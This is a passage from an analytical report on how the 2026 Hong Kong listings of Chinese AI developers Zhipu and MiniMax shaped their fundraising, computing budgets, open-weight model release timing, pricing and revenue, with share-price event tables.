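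The Hong Kong shares fell steeply after the announcements. By 12 June, Zhipu was 45% below its 29 May high and MiniMax was 53% below its 29 May close. A second listing can worry existing shareholders because it adds new shares, but these falls are poor evidence of how investors judged the plans because the lock-ups were also about to end. Sun also points to the planned US listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give investors other AI developers to buy.

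MiniMax's fall is even harder to interpret because its tutoring agreement became public over a weekend, so investors could first trade on the news on Monday 1 June, the day M3 launched. The shares opened higher and then plunged, so the Shanghai plan may not have alarmed investors at first. Zhipu's shares, which also jumped on the release of its GLM-5.2 model, later reached their record of HK$2,980 with the Shanghai plan still in place.

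Knowledge Atlas Technology reported on 7 July that Zhipu had completed its tutoring, the furthest documented step by either company. By early December there was no sign that either had started trading in Shanghai. Zhipu may have become less eager to list there after its July placement raised almost twice the 15 billion yuan (about HK$17 billion) it had sought on the mainland. MiniMax has more to gain from a mainland listing if investors there will pay more for its shares than investors in Hong Kong.

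### How the companies planned to use the money, and what they spent

| Money raised or sought | Stated use | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's January listing: HK$4.90 billion after costs | Uses listed in its prospectus | HK$4.59 billion spent by 30 June 2026 |
| Zhipu's July placement: HK$31.37 billion after costs | Research and computing; expansion, investments and acquisitions; working capital | All by the end of 2027 |
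| MiniMax's July fundraising: HK$15.88 billion after costs | 80% for AI infrastructure and model research; the rest for products and general purposes | The 80% by the end of 2027 |
| Zhipu's Shanghai plan: 15 billion yuan | 12 billion for foundation models, including computing clusters | Depends on the listing |

Zhipu's July notice gives no percentages, so shareholders cannot later check whether it spent as much on computing as it planned. The first item includes repaying loans that Zhipu had arranged for computing, so some of the new money may pay for computing it already has. Zhipu says it spent the January money as its prospectus promised, but the notice does not break that spending down into research, computing and products.

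Zhipu needed more computing power. In February it apologised for unreliable service after releasing GLM-5, and blamed a shortage of capacity. It spent the money it raised in January at about HK$0.8 billion a month, and would have to spend about HK$1.8 billion a month to use up the money from July by the end of 2027.

MiniMax's figures link the share sale to computing much more directly. According to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), MiniMax spent US$296.9 million on research and development in the first half, more than in all of 2025, mainly because it rented more computing for training. It also began to buy equipment, and its property and equipment rose from US$1.6 million to US$74.9 million in six months. Prepayments, receivables and similar assets rose by about US$249 million, but the accounts do not show how much of that increase was for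 computing.

Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026) reports that the July money will help pay for new AI chips and fast networks. In its *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), MiniMax says it expects this to add an average of US$92.6 million a month to research-related spending until the end of 2027. That would nearly triple monthly research and development spending, which averaged US$49.5 million in the first half.

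MiniMax used that forecast when it agreed to raise its 2026 limit on purchases from Alibaba Cloud to US$300 million, from US$115 million. It bought US$75.6 million in the first half, so it could buy about three times as much in the second. The limit doesn't commit MiniMax to spending that much, and chip shortages or the US rule of November could stop it from getting all the computing it can afford. But the filing is unusually clear evidence of a company raising its computing budget because it had sold shares.

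### Larger budgets, at a price the market sets

In July, MiniMax planned to spend far more even though its shares had lost more than three-quarters of their value since March, so its budget did not simply follow its share price. It also had time to wait for a better price. MiniMax used about US$500 million in the first half, judging by its cash, its borrowing and the proceeds of its listing. At that rate, the US$1.32 billion it held at the end of June would have lasted about 16 months.

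MiniMax may have sold anyway because it wanted to grow faster than its reserves allowed, or because managers feared that the unlocked shares would push the price even lower. It also had reason to hurry because Zhipu, a competitor, had raised HK$31.4 billion the day before.

The share price limited how much MiniMax could raise. Its mandate allowed it to issue up to 62.7 million new shares, worth HK$16.8 billion at the placement price of HK$268. To match the HK$31.4 billion Zhipu raised, it would have needed to issue 117 million shares at that price, almost twice the limit. Zhipu used only 22% of its mandate, while MiniMax used 88%. MiniMax sought a new mandate in August but said it had no concrete plan for it.

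Listing therefore loosened both companies' budgets, but the amount they raised for a given stake depended on investor sentiment when they sold, which still changes very quickly. Both shares rose by more than 20% during trading on 27 November, according to 第一财经's *智谱、MINIMAX双双涨超20%* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) reported that MiniMax was up 48% and Zhipu 20% on the morning of 4 December, but gave no reason. After a 48% rise, a company can raise the same sum by selling about a third fewer shares.

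Each company's July share sale raised money meant to last until the end of 2027, so neither has to revise its computing budget every time its share price moves. That holds only if they don't spend the money much faster than planned, and Zhipu's January money lasted barely six months. A much larger Zhipu lock-up expires on 8 January 2027, when early investors and staff with about 40% of its shares may start to sell. If its price then falls as MiniMax's did, Zhipu can keep spending the money it raised at HK$1,588 a share, but it will have to issue more shares to raise the same amount for its next round of computing.

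## Open-weight releases and launch timing

Zhipu's July placement came 26 days after it launched GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are free to download. On 12 June, the last trading day before the launch, Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,097. At that price, with the same 13% discount, it would have had to issue about 33 million new shares to raise HK$31.4 billion. After the post-launch rally, it needed only about 20 million. If open weights helped cause that rally, a listed developer can benefit financially from a model it gives away, even before anyone pays to use it.

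### What a company gains by publishing weights

The most obvious gain from releasing a model's weights is that more developers use it. Gordon (2026) reports in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* that Qwen appeals to start-ups that don't want to pay for American models, and that Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly with Qwen. The American company Cursor built a coding service, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not mention this at launch, and it became public only because users noticed. A company that publishes weights cannot count everyone who uses them, so it cannot report total use to shareholders.

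Zhipu can cite usage data from other companies. 第一财经's *智谱MaaS平台开发者数量突破1000万 GLM开源模型Token调用占比超60%* (2026) reports that, by Databricks' figures, Zhipu's GLM models accounted for at least 60% of open-weight model use on Databricks' platform in early November. Databricks is an American data company whose customers can run many different models. Zhipu also announced that its own platform had passed 10 million developers, roughly the number of programmers in China. That figure probably counts registrations, including foreign and dormant ones, because it is unlikely that nearly every Chinese programmer uses Zhipu.

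Releasing open weights also helps a company rank higher, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. A company can therefore have the world's best open-weight model without having the best model overall. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Investors can easily understand that claim, and it comes from a foreign government with no reason to favour Zhipu.

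Free weights can also increase paid use. The GLM-5.2 download is 1.51 terabytes, far too large for an ordinary computer to run (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Most users therefore have to pay a company to host the model, and Zhipu hopes they will choose it. Other hosts can compete with Zhipu, but some of them pay it. In October Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and agreed to share revenue according to use. The deal brought Zhipu foreign customers without requiring it to build a sales network abroad. Zhipu's shares rose more than 5%, according to a headline listed with 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026).

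### The launch of GLM-5.2

Zhipu sold access to GLM-5.2 before releasing the model's weights. On Saturday 13 June it opened the model to all subscribers to its GLM Coding Plan for programmers. It promised an API and the weights for the following week, according to 证券时报's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*. The weights came out under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial.

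| Date in Hong Kong | What happened | Share price, HK$ | Change | Abnormal return, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Last trading day before the launch | 1,097 | | |
| 15 June | First trading after the launch | 1,457 | +32.8% | +28 to +37 |
| 16 June | Weights not yet announced in Hong Kong | about 1,474 | +1.2% | −3 to +6 |
| 17 June | Zhipu publishes the weights | about 1,660 | +12.6% | +8 to +17 |
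| 18 June | First trading after news of the Shanghai listing | 2,094 | +26.1% | +22 to +31 |
| 22 June | Market value passes HK$1 trillion | 2,980 at the peak | up to +42% | |

财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026) reports the rises on 17 and 18 June, and the closing prices for 16 and 17 June are calculated from them by division. The abnormal returns are ranges because they assume that the Hang Seng Tech index moved by no more than 3% on any of these days and that Zhipu's β was 1.5. On those assumptions, the market could explain at most 4.5 percentage points of each day's change. The index stood at about 4,740 on the morning of 8 June and had fallen below 4,500 by 23 June, so a strong market is unlikely to explain Zhipu's rise.

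MiniMax, the only other listed company of Zhipu's kind, provides a second benchmark. On the morning of 15 June, Zhipu was up 37% and MiniMax was up 2%, according to 钛媒体's *大模型港股走强，智谱一度涨超40%*. Zhipu's abnormal return relative to MiniMax was therefore 35 percentage points, so investors were reacting mostly to something specific to Zhipu.

Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that Zhipu's shares rose as much as 42% on 22 June and its value passed HK$1 trillion (US$128 billion). Two days later, Zhipu was considering a multibillion-dollar share sale, according to Dina (2026) in *Zhipu share sale*.

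### How much the open weights contributed

The largest daily closing gain came before anyone could download the weights. *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) describes a plan to publish them later that week, although its headline suggests they were already out. Investors did know about the promise. 证券时报's *智谱：已推出最新一代旗舰模型GLM-5.2* reports that at midday on 15 June, with its shares already rising sharply, Zhipu told the stock exchange that it would publish the weights and expected the model to increase use of its paid API. The first day's rise therefore reflects both the model and the promise to publish its weights.

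The release of GLM-5.2's weights on 17 June was hardly a surprise, and some of the value of openness was presumably already in Monday's share price. Zhipu's shares rose 12.6% on the day of the release, but the rise also followed two other announcements. According to 钛媒体's *智谱开源GLM-5.2国产算力全面适配，大涨16%*, Zhipu said that the model ran on several kinds of Chinese chip and ranked first among available models on Code Arena, where users compare models' programming work without knowing which model did it. (It ranked second if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was then unavailable, is included.) The publication of the weights may therefore have added less than 12.6%, perhaps much less.

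The next day's 26.1% rise is even harder to attribute. On 17 June the securities regulator's website showed that Zhipu had reached the final check in its preparation for a Shanghai listing. 第一财经 reported this at 16:35, after Hong Kong trading had ended, so investors did not trade on the news until 18 June.

American events also helped Zhipu's shares. The US government had just used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and its other leading model, so programmers needed a substitute. Prices for American models were also rising, and Zhipu's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to Chang. But MiniMax also sells cheap models abroad, and its shares barely moved on 15 June, so Zhipu probably benefited because its model was good enough to replace what Anthropic had withdrawn.

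Accounts of Zhipu's API prices conflict. 财联社's *港股AI双雄遭空头伏击，7月迎超千亿港元解禁潮* (2026) attributes part of the rally to an API price increase of 30% or more. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* quotes Zhipu's launch announcement as offering the "same API pricing as GLM-5.1". Zhipu had raised prices when it published GLM-5.1 in April, so 财联社 may be referring to an earlier increase.

The small supply of tradable shares magnified the rally. Only about 2.67% of Zhipu's shares were free to trade at the time, worth about HK$18 billion at a price of HK$1,500. Mainland investors had been able to buy the shares through the link between the exchanges since 8 June, and in two weeks they bought more than HK$5 billion, net of sales, equivalent to more than a quarter of the tradable shares. The link helps to explain why a good model could nearly triple the price within five trading days, although it cannot have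 started the rally, since the shares fell during its first week.

The effects of openness and quality are especially hard to separate, because investors rewarded GLM-5.2 for a position that required both. With closed weights, it would have been one more good model behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and open weights would have attracted little notice if the model had been weak. The later launches are a better test, because Zhipu again promised open weights but investors reacted quite differently.

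### Launches that investors ignored or punished

| Launch | Trading measured | Zhipu | Benchmark | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 15 June, morning | +37% | MiniMax +2% | +35 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 August, close | −13.3% | Hang Seng Tech −0.9% | −12.4 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 August, midday | −16.6% | MiniMax −12.2% | −4.4 points |
| GLM-5.4 | 24 November, late morning | −3.2% | MiniMax −0.8% | −2.4 points |

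Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August and promised to release the weights in two weeks. The model scored about 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on Zhipu's own coding test. The shares still closed 3.6% lower that day, at HK$1,270, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. They fell 13.3% on the following Tuesday.

新浪财富汇, citing the brokerage Daiwa, blames GLM-5.3 for Tuesday's fall in Zhipu's shares. Investors had wanted a larger flagship, but Zhipu had given GLM-5.2 more training without changing its size. However, MiniMax's shares fell 12% the same day without a launch, and American stock futures were also falling. (新浪财富汇 dates the midday prices to 19 August, but it published them that morning, so they must be from the 18th.) The market's response to GLM-5.3 looks disastrous if Zhipu's shares are compared with the index, but only mildly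 disappointing if they are compared with MiniMax's. MiniMax is the fairer comparison because the two companies' shares tend to react to the same news about AI.

GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November, after the market had closed. The next morning Zhipu's shares rose as much as 15%, then lost all of that gain (每日经济新闻, *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%*, 2026). They closed 6.2% lower at HK$319, four-fifths below the July placement price. AI shares were rallying around the world that day, which makes the fall look worse, but it was still small for Zhipu, whose shares had lost nearly 17% on 2 July.

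张 (2026), in *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？*, explains why a technical advance did not impress investors. Zhipu made GLM-5.4 from an existing model by passing each query twice through 28 of its 78 layers. This avoids the one-time cost of training a new model from scratch but makes every answer more expensive to compute. Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, had already fallen from 50% to 26.4% in a year. Early investors' shares were also due to come on to the market in January, and a plan announced on 10 November to buy back up to HK$4 billion of shares had not stopped the decline in the share price.

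MiniMax's M3 had a worse reception, with the company's shares falling 15.7% on 1 June. MiniMax claimed a better score than GPT-5.5 on one coding test, but the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis placed M3 only ninth among leading models, according to 钛媒体's *4100亿跌到1000亿，MiniMax怎么了？*. A week after the launch, MiniMax halved its API price, and JPMorgan cut its price target for the shares from HK$1,100 to HK$400. M3 was not the only cause of the share decline, however, because Zhipu's shares also fell steeply between late May and mid-June.

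Investors did reward a later open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and Zhipu's shares rose more than 12%, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump*. Zhipu revealed at the same time that it had been running the model anonymously on 100,000 Chinese chips and that the model had become extremely popular. This news could have mattered more to investors than the licence, since it suggests that Zhipu can serve many customers without American hardware.

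Open weights alone do not raise the share price. Zhipu promised them for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but investors responded to the two models in opposite ways. They seem to have valued evidence that Zhipu had moved ahead of its rivals or could earn more from its models. In June, the weights helped outsiders confirm that Zhipu had moved ahead.

### Release dates, delays and financial events

The table lists the main releases, dated from when outside users first got access to each model. It omits most smaller and specialised models. It is least complete for the second half of 2026 and for Alibaba, which releases many versions of Qwen. The final column gives the financial results, listing, share sale or lock-up expiry closest in date to each release.

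| Firm and model | Launch | Days until weights | Nearest financial event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu GLM-4-32B | 14 April 2025 | 0 | Not yet listed |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 0 | Not yet listed |
| Zhipu GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | 0 | Not yet listed |
| Zhipu GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 0 | Listing, 17 days later |
| Zhipu GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 0 | Listing, 34 days earlier |
| Zhipu GLM-5.1 | 27 March 2026 | 12 | Annual results, 4 days later |
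| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 4 | Lock-up expiry, 25 days later; placement, 26 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | about 14 | Half-year results, at most 17 days later |
| Zhipu GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | No date given | Lock-up expiry, 46 days later |
| MiniMax-01 | 15 January 2025 | 0 | Not yet listed |
| MiniMax M1 | 17 June 2025 | 0 | Not yet listed |
| MiniMax M2 | 27 October 2025 | 0 | Not yet listed |
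| MiniMax M2.1 | 23 December 2025 | about 3 | Listing, 17 days later |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | about 1 | Annual results, 18 days later |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | about 25 | Annual results, 16 days earlier |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 June 2026 | Unclear | Lock-up expiry, 38 days later |
| MiniMax M3.1-Flash-Preview | 28 September 2026 | Unclear | Lock-up expiry, about 11 days later |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-Max | 29 January 2025 | Closed | Results, 22 days later |
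| Alibaba Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | 0 | Results, 16 days later |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | Closed | Results, 26 days earlier |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5 | 16 February 2026 | 0 | Results, 31 days later |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 0 | Private |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 0 | Private |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 0 | Private |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 0 | Private |
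| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 0 | Private |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 0 | Private |
| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | 0 | Private |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August 2026 | Unclear | Private |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 0 | Private |
| Moonshot Kimi K2-0905 | 5 September 2025 | 0 | Private |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 0 | Private |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 0 | Private |
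| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 0 | Private |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | By 18 August 2026 | Unclear | Private |

The next table gives the median number of days between consecutive launches. A gap that began in 2025 and ended in 2026 counts as "after". The table omits Alibaba because its listing status did not change and its median would depend mostly on which Qwen versions one counted.

| Firm | Before the January 2026 listings | After |
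|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 83 days (3 gaps) | 62 days (5 gaps) |
| MiniMax | 132 days (3 gaps) | 63 days (4 gaps) |
| DeepSeek | 63 days (5 gaps) | 128 days (2 gaps) |
| Moonshot | 59 days (2 gaps) | 82 or 83 days (3 gaps) |

The two companies that listed sped up their launches, while the two that stayed private slowed down. One would expect this if listed companies need a steady supply of good news. Chip shortages or competition that affected all four companies equally cannot explain the difference.

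But the medians are based on very few gaps between releases, so one overlooked release could change several of them. MiniMax had also sped up before it listed, launching M2.1 only 57 days after M2. DeepSeek's long gap came before V4, a new generation of model, which takes longer than an update. The faster pace did not last. Zhipu took 101 days to follow GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.4, and MiniMax took nearly four months to follow M3 with the M3.1 preview. Both slowdowns came after the July share sales, when the companies needed investors' money less urgently, though larger or more difficult models would also have slowed releases.

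Zhipu released models faster partly because it changed less between them. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and went back to GLM-5's base for GLM-5.4. *Want your company to remain innovative?* similarly found that companies introduce more innovations after listing, but more conservative ones. If Zhipu was trying to please investors, it misjudged them, because Daiwa reported that they wanted a bigger model. On the day it launched GLM-5.4, Zhipu announced that a much larger model would follow soon, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Zhipu may have been answering its critics, or it may simply have finished a long-planned model. It also had the money from July to spend, so a larger model by the end of the year would have been unsurprising either way.

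### Whether launches come before financial events

Zhipu and MiniMax each launched a model 17 days before listing. They have since launched nine more, five of them in the 30 days before financial results, a share sale or a lock-up expiry.

To judge whether five is a lot, one can ask how many would fall in those periods by accident. Between its listing and 5 December, Zhipu had three such 30-day periods in 331 days, treating the July lock-up expiry and placement as one event. MiniMax had four in 330 days. With five launches by Zhipu and four by MiniMax, the expected number is:

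5 × (90 / 331) + 4 × (120 / 330) = 2.8

If the companies chose their dates at random, there would be five or more such launches out of nine about 11% of the time. That is suggestive, but the evidence is considerably weaker if GLM-5.1 is dated from the release of its weights. The model reached subscribers four days before Zhipu's annual results, but its weights came out after the results, on 8 April, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). Using that date leaves four such launches, and four or more would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

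The companies also had other reasons to choose these dates. GLM-4.7 and M2.1 came out a day apart, as did GLM-5 and M2.5, and DeepSeek released V4-Pro-0813 a day before GLM-5.3, so the rivals may have been racing each other. The February launches, like that of Qwen3.5, came shortly before or during the Lunar New Year holiday, when many people in China have time to try new apps. Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to all its subscribers on a Saturday, just after Anthropic had to withdraw its models. This suggests Zhipu was hurrying to reach Anthropic's stranded customers, since a company thinking mainly about its share price might have waited for a trading day.

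Among the releases discussed here, GLM-5.2 is the one whose timing was worth the most to shareholders. Zhipu could not normally sell new shares until early July, so a mid-June launch gave investors time to test the model before the share placement. An August launch would have been too late for that. Zhipu's managers must have known this, but there is no evidence that they moved the date because of it.

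### Did shareholders make these companies open?

Zhipu and MiniMax were publishing weights well before they listed. MiniMax published MiniMax-01 a year before its listing, and Zhipu published the weights of all four 2025 models in the table on the day it launched them. This suggests that impressing stock market investors was not their main reason, because they should then have started, or become more generous, when they listed.

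Zhipu and MiniMax have taken longer to publish their weights since they listed. Before the listings, the longest delay in the table was about three days. Afterwards, Zhipu waited 12 days with GLM-5.1, four with GLM-5.2 and about two weeks with GLM-5.3, and it set no date for GLM-5.4. MiniMax waited about 25 days with M2.7. During such a delay, only the developer can sell the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu gave a safety evaluation as its reason for the GLM-5.3 delay, and the dates don't show how much each reason mattered. But a company using free weights to excite investors would be unlikely to delay those weights longer than it did before listing, unless it thought investors cared more about subscriptions.

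DeepSeek and Moonshot are further evidence against a stock market motive. Neither has a share price to support, yet they published the weights on launch day for every release in the table with clear timing. They compete for the same developers and for the top of the open-weight rankings, which is reason enough to publish. Their releases also put pressure on Zhipu and MiniMax, because a developer who can download Kimi or DeepSeek for free has little need to pay for a closed model that is no better.

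Neither fact rules out publicity aimed at investors in general. Zhipu and MiniMax were raising private money in 2025 and preparing to list, and a model with many users would have impressed venture capital funds as well as the public. Moonshot also depends on outside investors, who valued it at US$10 billion in a January funding round and at US$18 billion by April, according to Gordon. DeepSeek is harder to explain this way, because it published its weights even though its founder's hedge fund paid for its early work, including R1.

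## Pressure for revenue: prices, products and closed models

Zhipu and MiniMax may gain from giving models away, but they now have to publicly report their models' revenue twice a year. Analysts publish forecasts before each set of results, so a company can fall short of them even when its revenue is growing several-fold. JRJ's *智谱上半年营收9.539亿元 同比增长约400%* (2026) shows that Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about five times as high as a year earlier, but 29% below the 1.35 billion yuan analysts had forecast.

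### What the two start-ups reported

Zhipu's figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026), issued under its new registered name, Z.AI. MiniMax's come from a March press release, MiniMax (2026), and the interim results it published in August. Adjusted losses exclude share-based pay, listing costs and paper losses on investors' shares and bonds.

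| | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724m yuan | 954m yuan | US$79.0m | US$116.6m |
| Growth on a year earlier | 132% | 400% | 159% | 283% |
| Largest source | Models on customers' own machines, 74% | API and subscriptions, 87% | Consumer apps, 67% | Businesses and developers, 63% |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 26.4% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
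| Research and development | 3,180m yuan | 2,131m yuan | US$252.8m | US$296.9m |
| Reported loss | 4,718m yuan | 2,072m yuan | US$1,870m | US$358.0m |
| Adjusted loss | 3,182m yuan | 1,964m yuan | US$250.9m | US$293.0m |
| Adjusted loss per unit of revenue | 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Both companies compare each half-year with the same months a year earlier, which doesn't show what changed around the time they listed. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year gives figures for the second half, the last before the listings. MiniMax's gross margin fell from about 34% in that half to 18% in the next, although the company reports a rise from 12.1% a year earlier. Its adjusted loss grew from US$112 million to US$293 million, slightly faster than its revenue. Zhipu's adjusted loss also grew, but its loss per yuan of revenue fell from 2.7 yuan to 2.1.

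Zhipu and MiniMax did not respond to public scrutiny by cutting research. Compared with the previous half-year, research and development costs rose by about a third at Zhipu and more than doubled at MiniMax, while both companies spent less on selling and marketing than a year earlier. These accounts are evidence against the kind of short-termism Stein described. However, they give only total research and development spending, and most of the increase paid for computing power to train models, which investors were keen to fund.

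Investors mostly accepted the losses. Zhipu's shares rose 32% on 1 April, the day after its first annual results, even though its loss had widened by 60%. MiniMax's shares rose 14% the same day. South China Morning Post's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* attributes both rises to earnings, but MiniMax had reported four weeks earlier, so its rise is a better measure of the general mood about AI shares. Subtracting it from Zhipu's rise leaves an abnormal return of 18 percentage points. In August, MiniMax's shares were up 3.6% by lunchtime on the day after its results. Zhipu's shares reached a two-week high after its results, despite the revenue shortfall. Its operating loss was smaller than analysts had expected, and managers also gave a much more flattering revenue figure.

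### Annualised recurring revenue

That figure was annualised recurring revenue, which is the latest month's subscription or usage revenue multiplied by twelve. Zhipu reported US$1.6 billion for August, up from US$1.0 billion in early July. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) calculates that August alone brought in about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as the whole first half. MiniMax reported US$150 million for February and, according to Yicai's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026), more than US$800 million for August.

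Half-year accounts for a company growing this fast are out of date when they appear, so the monthly figure is useful. But it is easy to inflate, because each extra dollar of revenue in the chosen month adds twelve dollars to the annualised figure. That gives managers a reason to schedule launches and subscription offers for that month. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August and opened its subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, to everyone. Those decisions may have had nothing to do with the results announcement at the end of the month, but they made August a favourable month on which to base an annualised figure.

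Some of Zhipu's other growth figures seem inconsistent. The company says token use on its platform rose more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, while its average API price doubled. If both figures applied to all its business, revenue would have risen about 80-fold. The platform earned about 27 million yuan a month in the second half of 2025, so it would have earned more than 2 billion yuan in August, over twice the actual amount. Much of the extra use was probably on fixed-price subscriptions or cheap models, which the average API price may not reflect.

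### Price changes and the move to business customers

Most of the changes came before a fall in the share price or a poor set of results, which suggests that investors were not forcing the start-ups to earn more.

| Date | Change | Share price at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | Businesses and developers supply about 41% of MiniMax's revenue, up from 29% in the first nine months | Not yet listed |
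| February 2026 | Zhipu raises Coding Plan prices by 30% and ends discounts on first purchases | On the way to more than quintupling by 1 April |
| By 31 March 2026 | Zhipu's API prices are 83% higher than at the end of 2025 | Same |
| June 2026 | MiniMax halves M3's API price | Down 15.7% on M3's launch day |
| August 2026 | Zhipu opens the Coding Plan to everyone and prices GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of GLM-5.2 | More than half below June's peak |

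Zhipu had raised its API prices by 83% by the time it published its first results as a listed company, and by 101% by the end of August. If the two figures measure the same thing, prices rose by only about 10% in the five months after those results. Zhipu's computing shortage, which began in February, explains the timing better than shareholder pressure does. Higher prices discourage some use and bring in more money from the rest. By August, Zhipu could serve GLM-5.3-Flash from its large cluster of Chinese chips, and it cut prices at the low end of its range.

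Price cuts by rivals also limited what either company could charge. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) reports that average model prices in China fell by 92% between May 2024, when DeepSeek started a price war, and January 2025. The Standard names Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the companies cutting prices in 2026. MiniMax's Yan Junjie also plans to compete on price. He told analysts in August that M3.1 should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch, which would allow lower prices.

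Both start-ups also changed what they sell. Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models for state-owned companies, banks and government agencies. Before the listing, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said he wanted half of revenue to come from the API. By the first half of 2026, the API and subscriptions supplied 86.5% of revenue, while revenue from installed models had fallen by a fifth in a year. Zhipu says it deliberately scaled back some of that work.

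That was an odd choice for a company under pressure to make a profit, because installed models had a gross margin of 37.9%, compared with 24.6% for the API. It makes more sense if investors were rewarding growth. Analysts at Huatai Securities praised the shift in April because they expected AI agents to drive up demand. In Aghion and Stein's model, managers favor growth over margins when investors do. But Zhipu had chosen the direction before it had public shareholders, so at most those shareholders encouraged it to go further.

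MiniMax's shift was larger. In the first nine months of 2025, about 71% of its revenue came from consumer apps, mainly Talkie, which offers AI companions, and Hailuo, which generates video. By August 2026, according to Yicai, business customers accounted for about 80% of its annualised recurring revenue. Yan said the company now used about four times as much computing power to train text models as to train video models. The shift began in the last quarter of 2025, before MiniMax listed and before investors' enthusiasm moved to coding tools and agents, though that enthusiasm may have sped it up.

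MiniMax's move towards business services has not yet made it more profitable. China Innovation Watch puts the gross margin on those services at 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 23.3% for the whole company. Those figures imply a margin of about 4% on consumer apps. If that stayed the same, the margin on business services must have fallen to about 26% in the first half of 2026, close to Zhipu's. The drop was probably because MiniMax was selling far more computing at low prices.

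### Zhipu's promise to put research before profit

On 11 July 2026, two days after Zhipu sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares, its co-founder Tang Jie wrote to staff that the company would spend the next two years on frontier research. He wrote that Zhipu "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications" (quoted in Jiang, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*). Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tang described as the sum of all human intelligence.

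On the next trading day, Zhipu's shares closed almost flat, while MiniMax's fell 17%. MiniMax's discounted share sale and the end of its lock-up are more likely causes of the gap than the letter. Yan had promised a few days earlier to pursue AGI and to take no salary until MiniMax achieved it, but his shareholders sold anyway.

The letter is weaker evidence of indifference to revenue than it seems. Zhipu already had the money, so it risked little by promising patience then. Tang ruled out quick earnings from applications, which were never Zhipu's main business, but said nothing about charging less for the API. Seven weeks later the company was advertising a 60% increase in annualised recurring revenue since early July. A promise to pursue AGI can also please investors who bought the shares for that reason.

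Zhipu could make such a promise because few people expected it to make a profit soon. Mo and Baptista, in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, cite a JPMorgan forecast of 5 billion yuan in revenue for 2026 and an adjusted profit by 2028. If Zhipu matched its August revenue every month until December, its total for the year would pass 5 billion yuan even without counting July.

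Although investors had tolerated losses, Zhipu's shares fell 73%, from HK$1,195 on 31 August to HK$319 on 24 November, with no scheduled accounts published in between. In late March the two start-ups had been worth about 400 times their annual revenue, according to Jose Maria Macedo of the research firm Delphi Digital. He thought investors were paying extra because they had no other way to buy into Chinese AI model developers. At that valuation, a company can meet its revenue forecasts and still lose most of its market value when investors become less optimistic.

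### Alibaba's AI revenue targets

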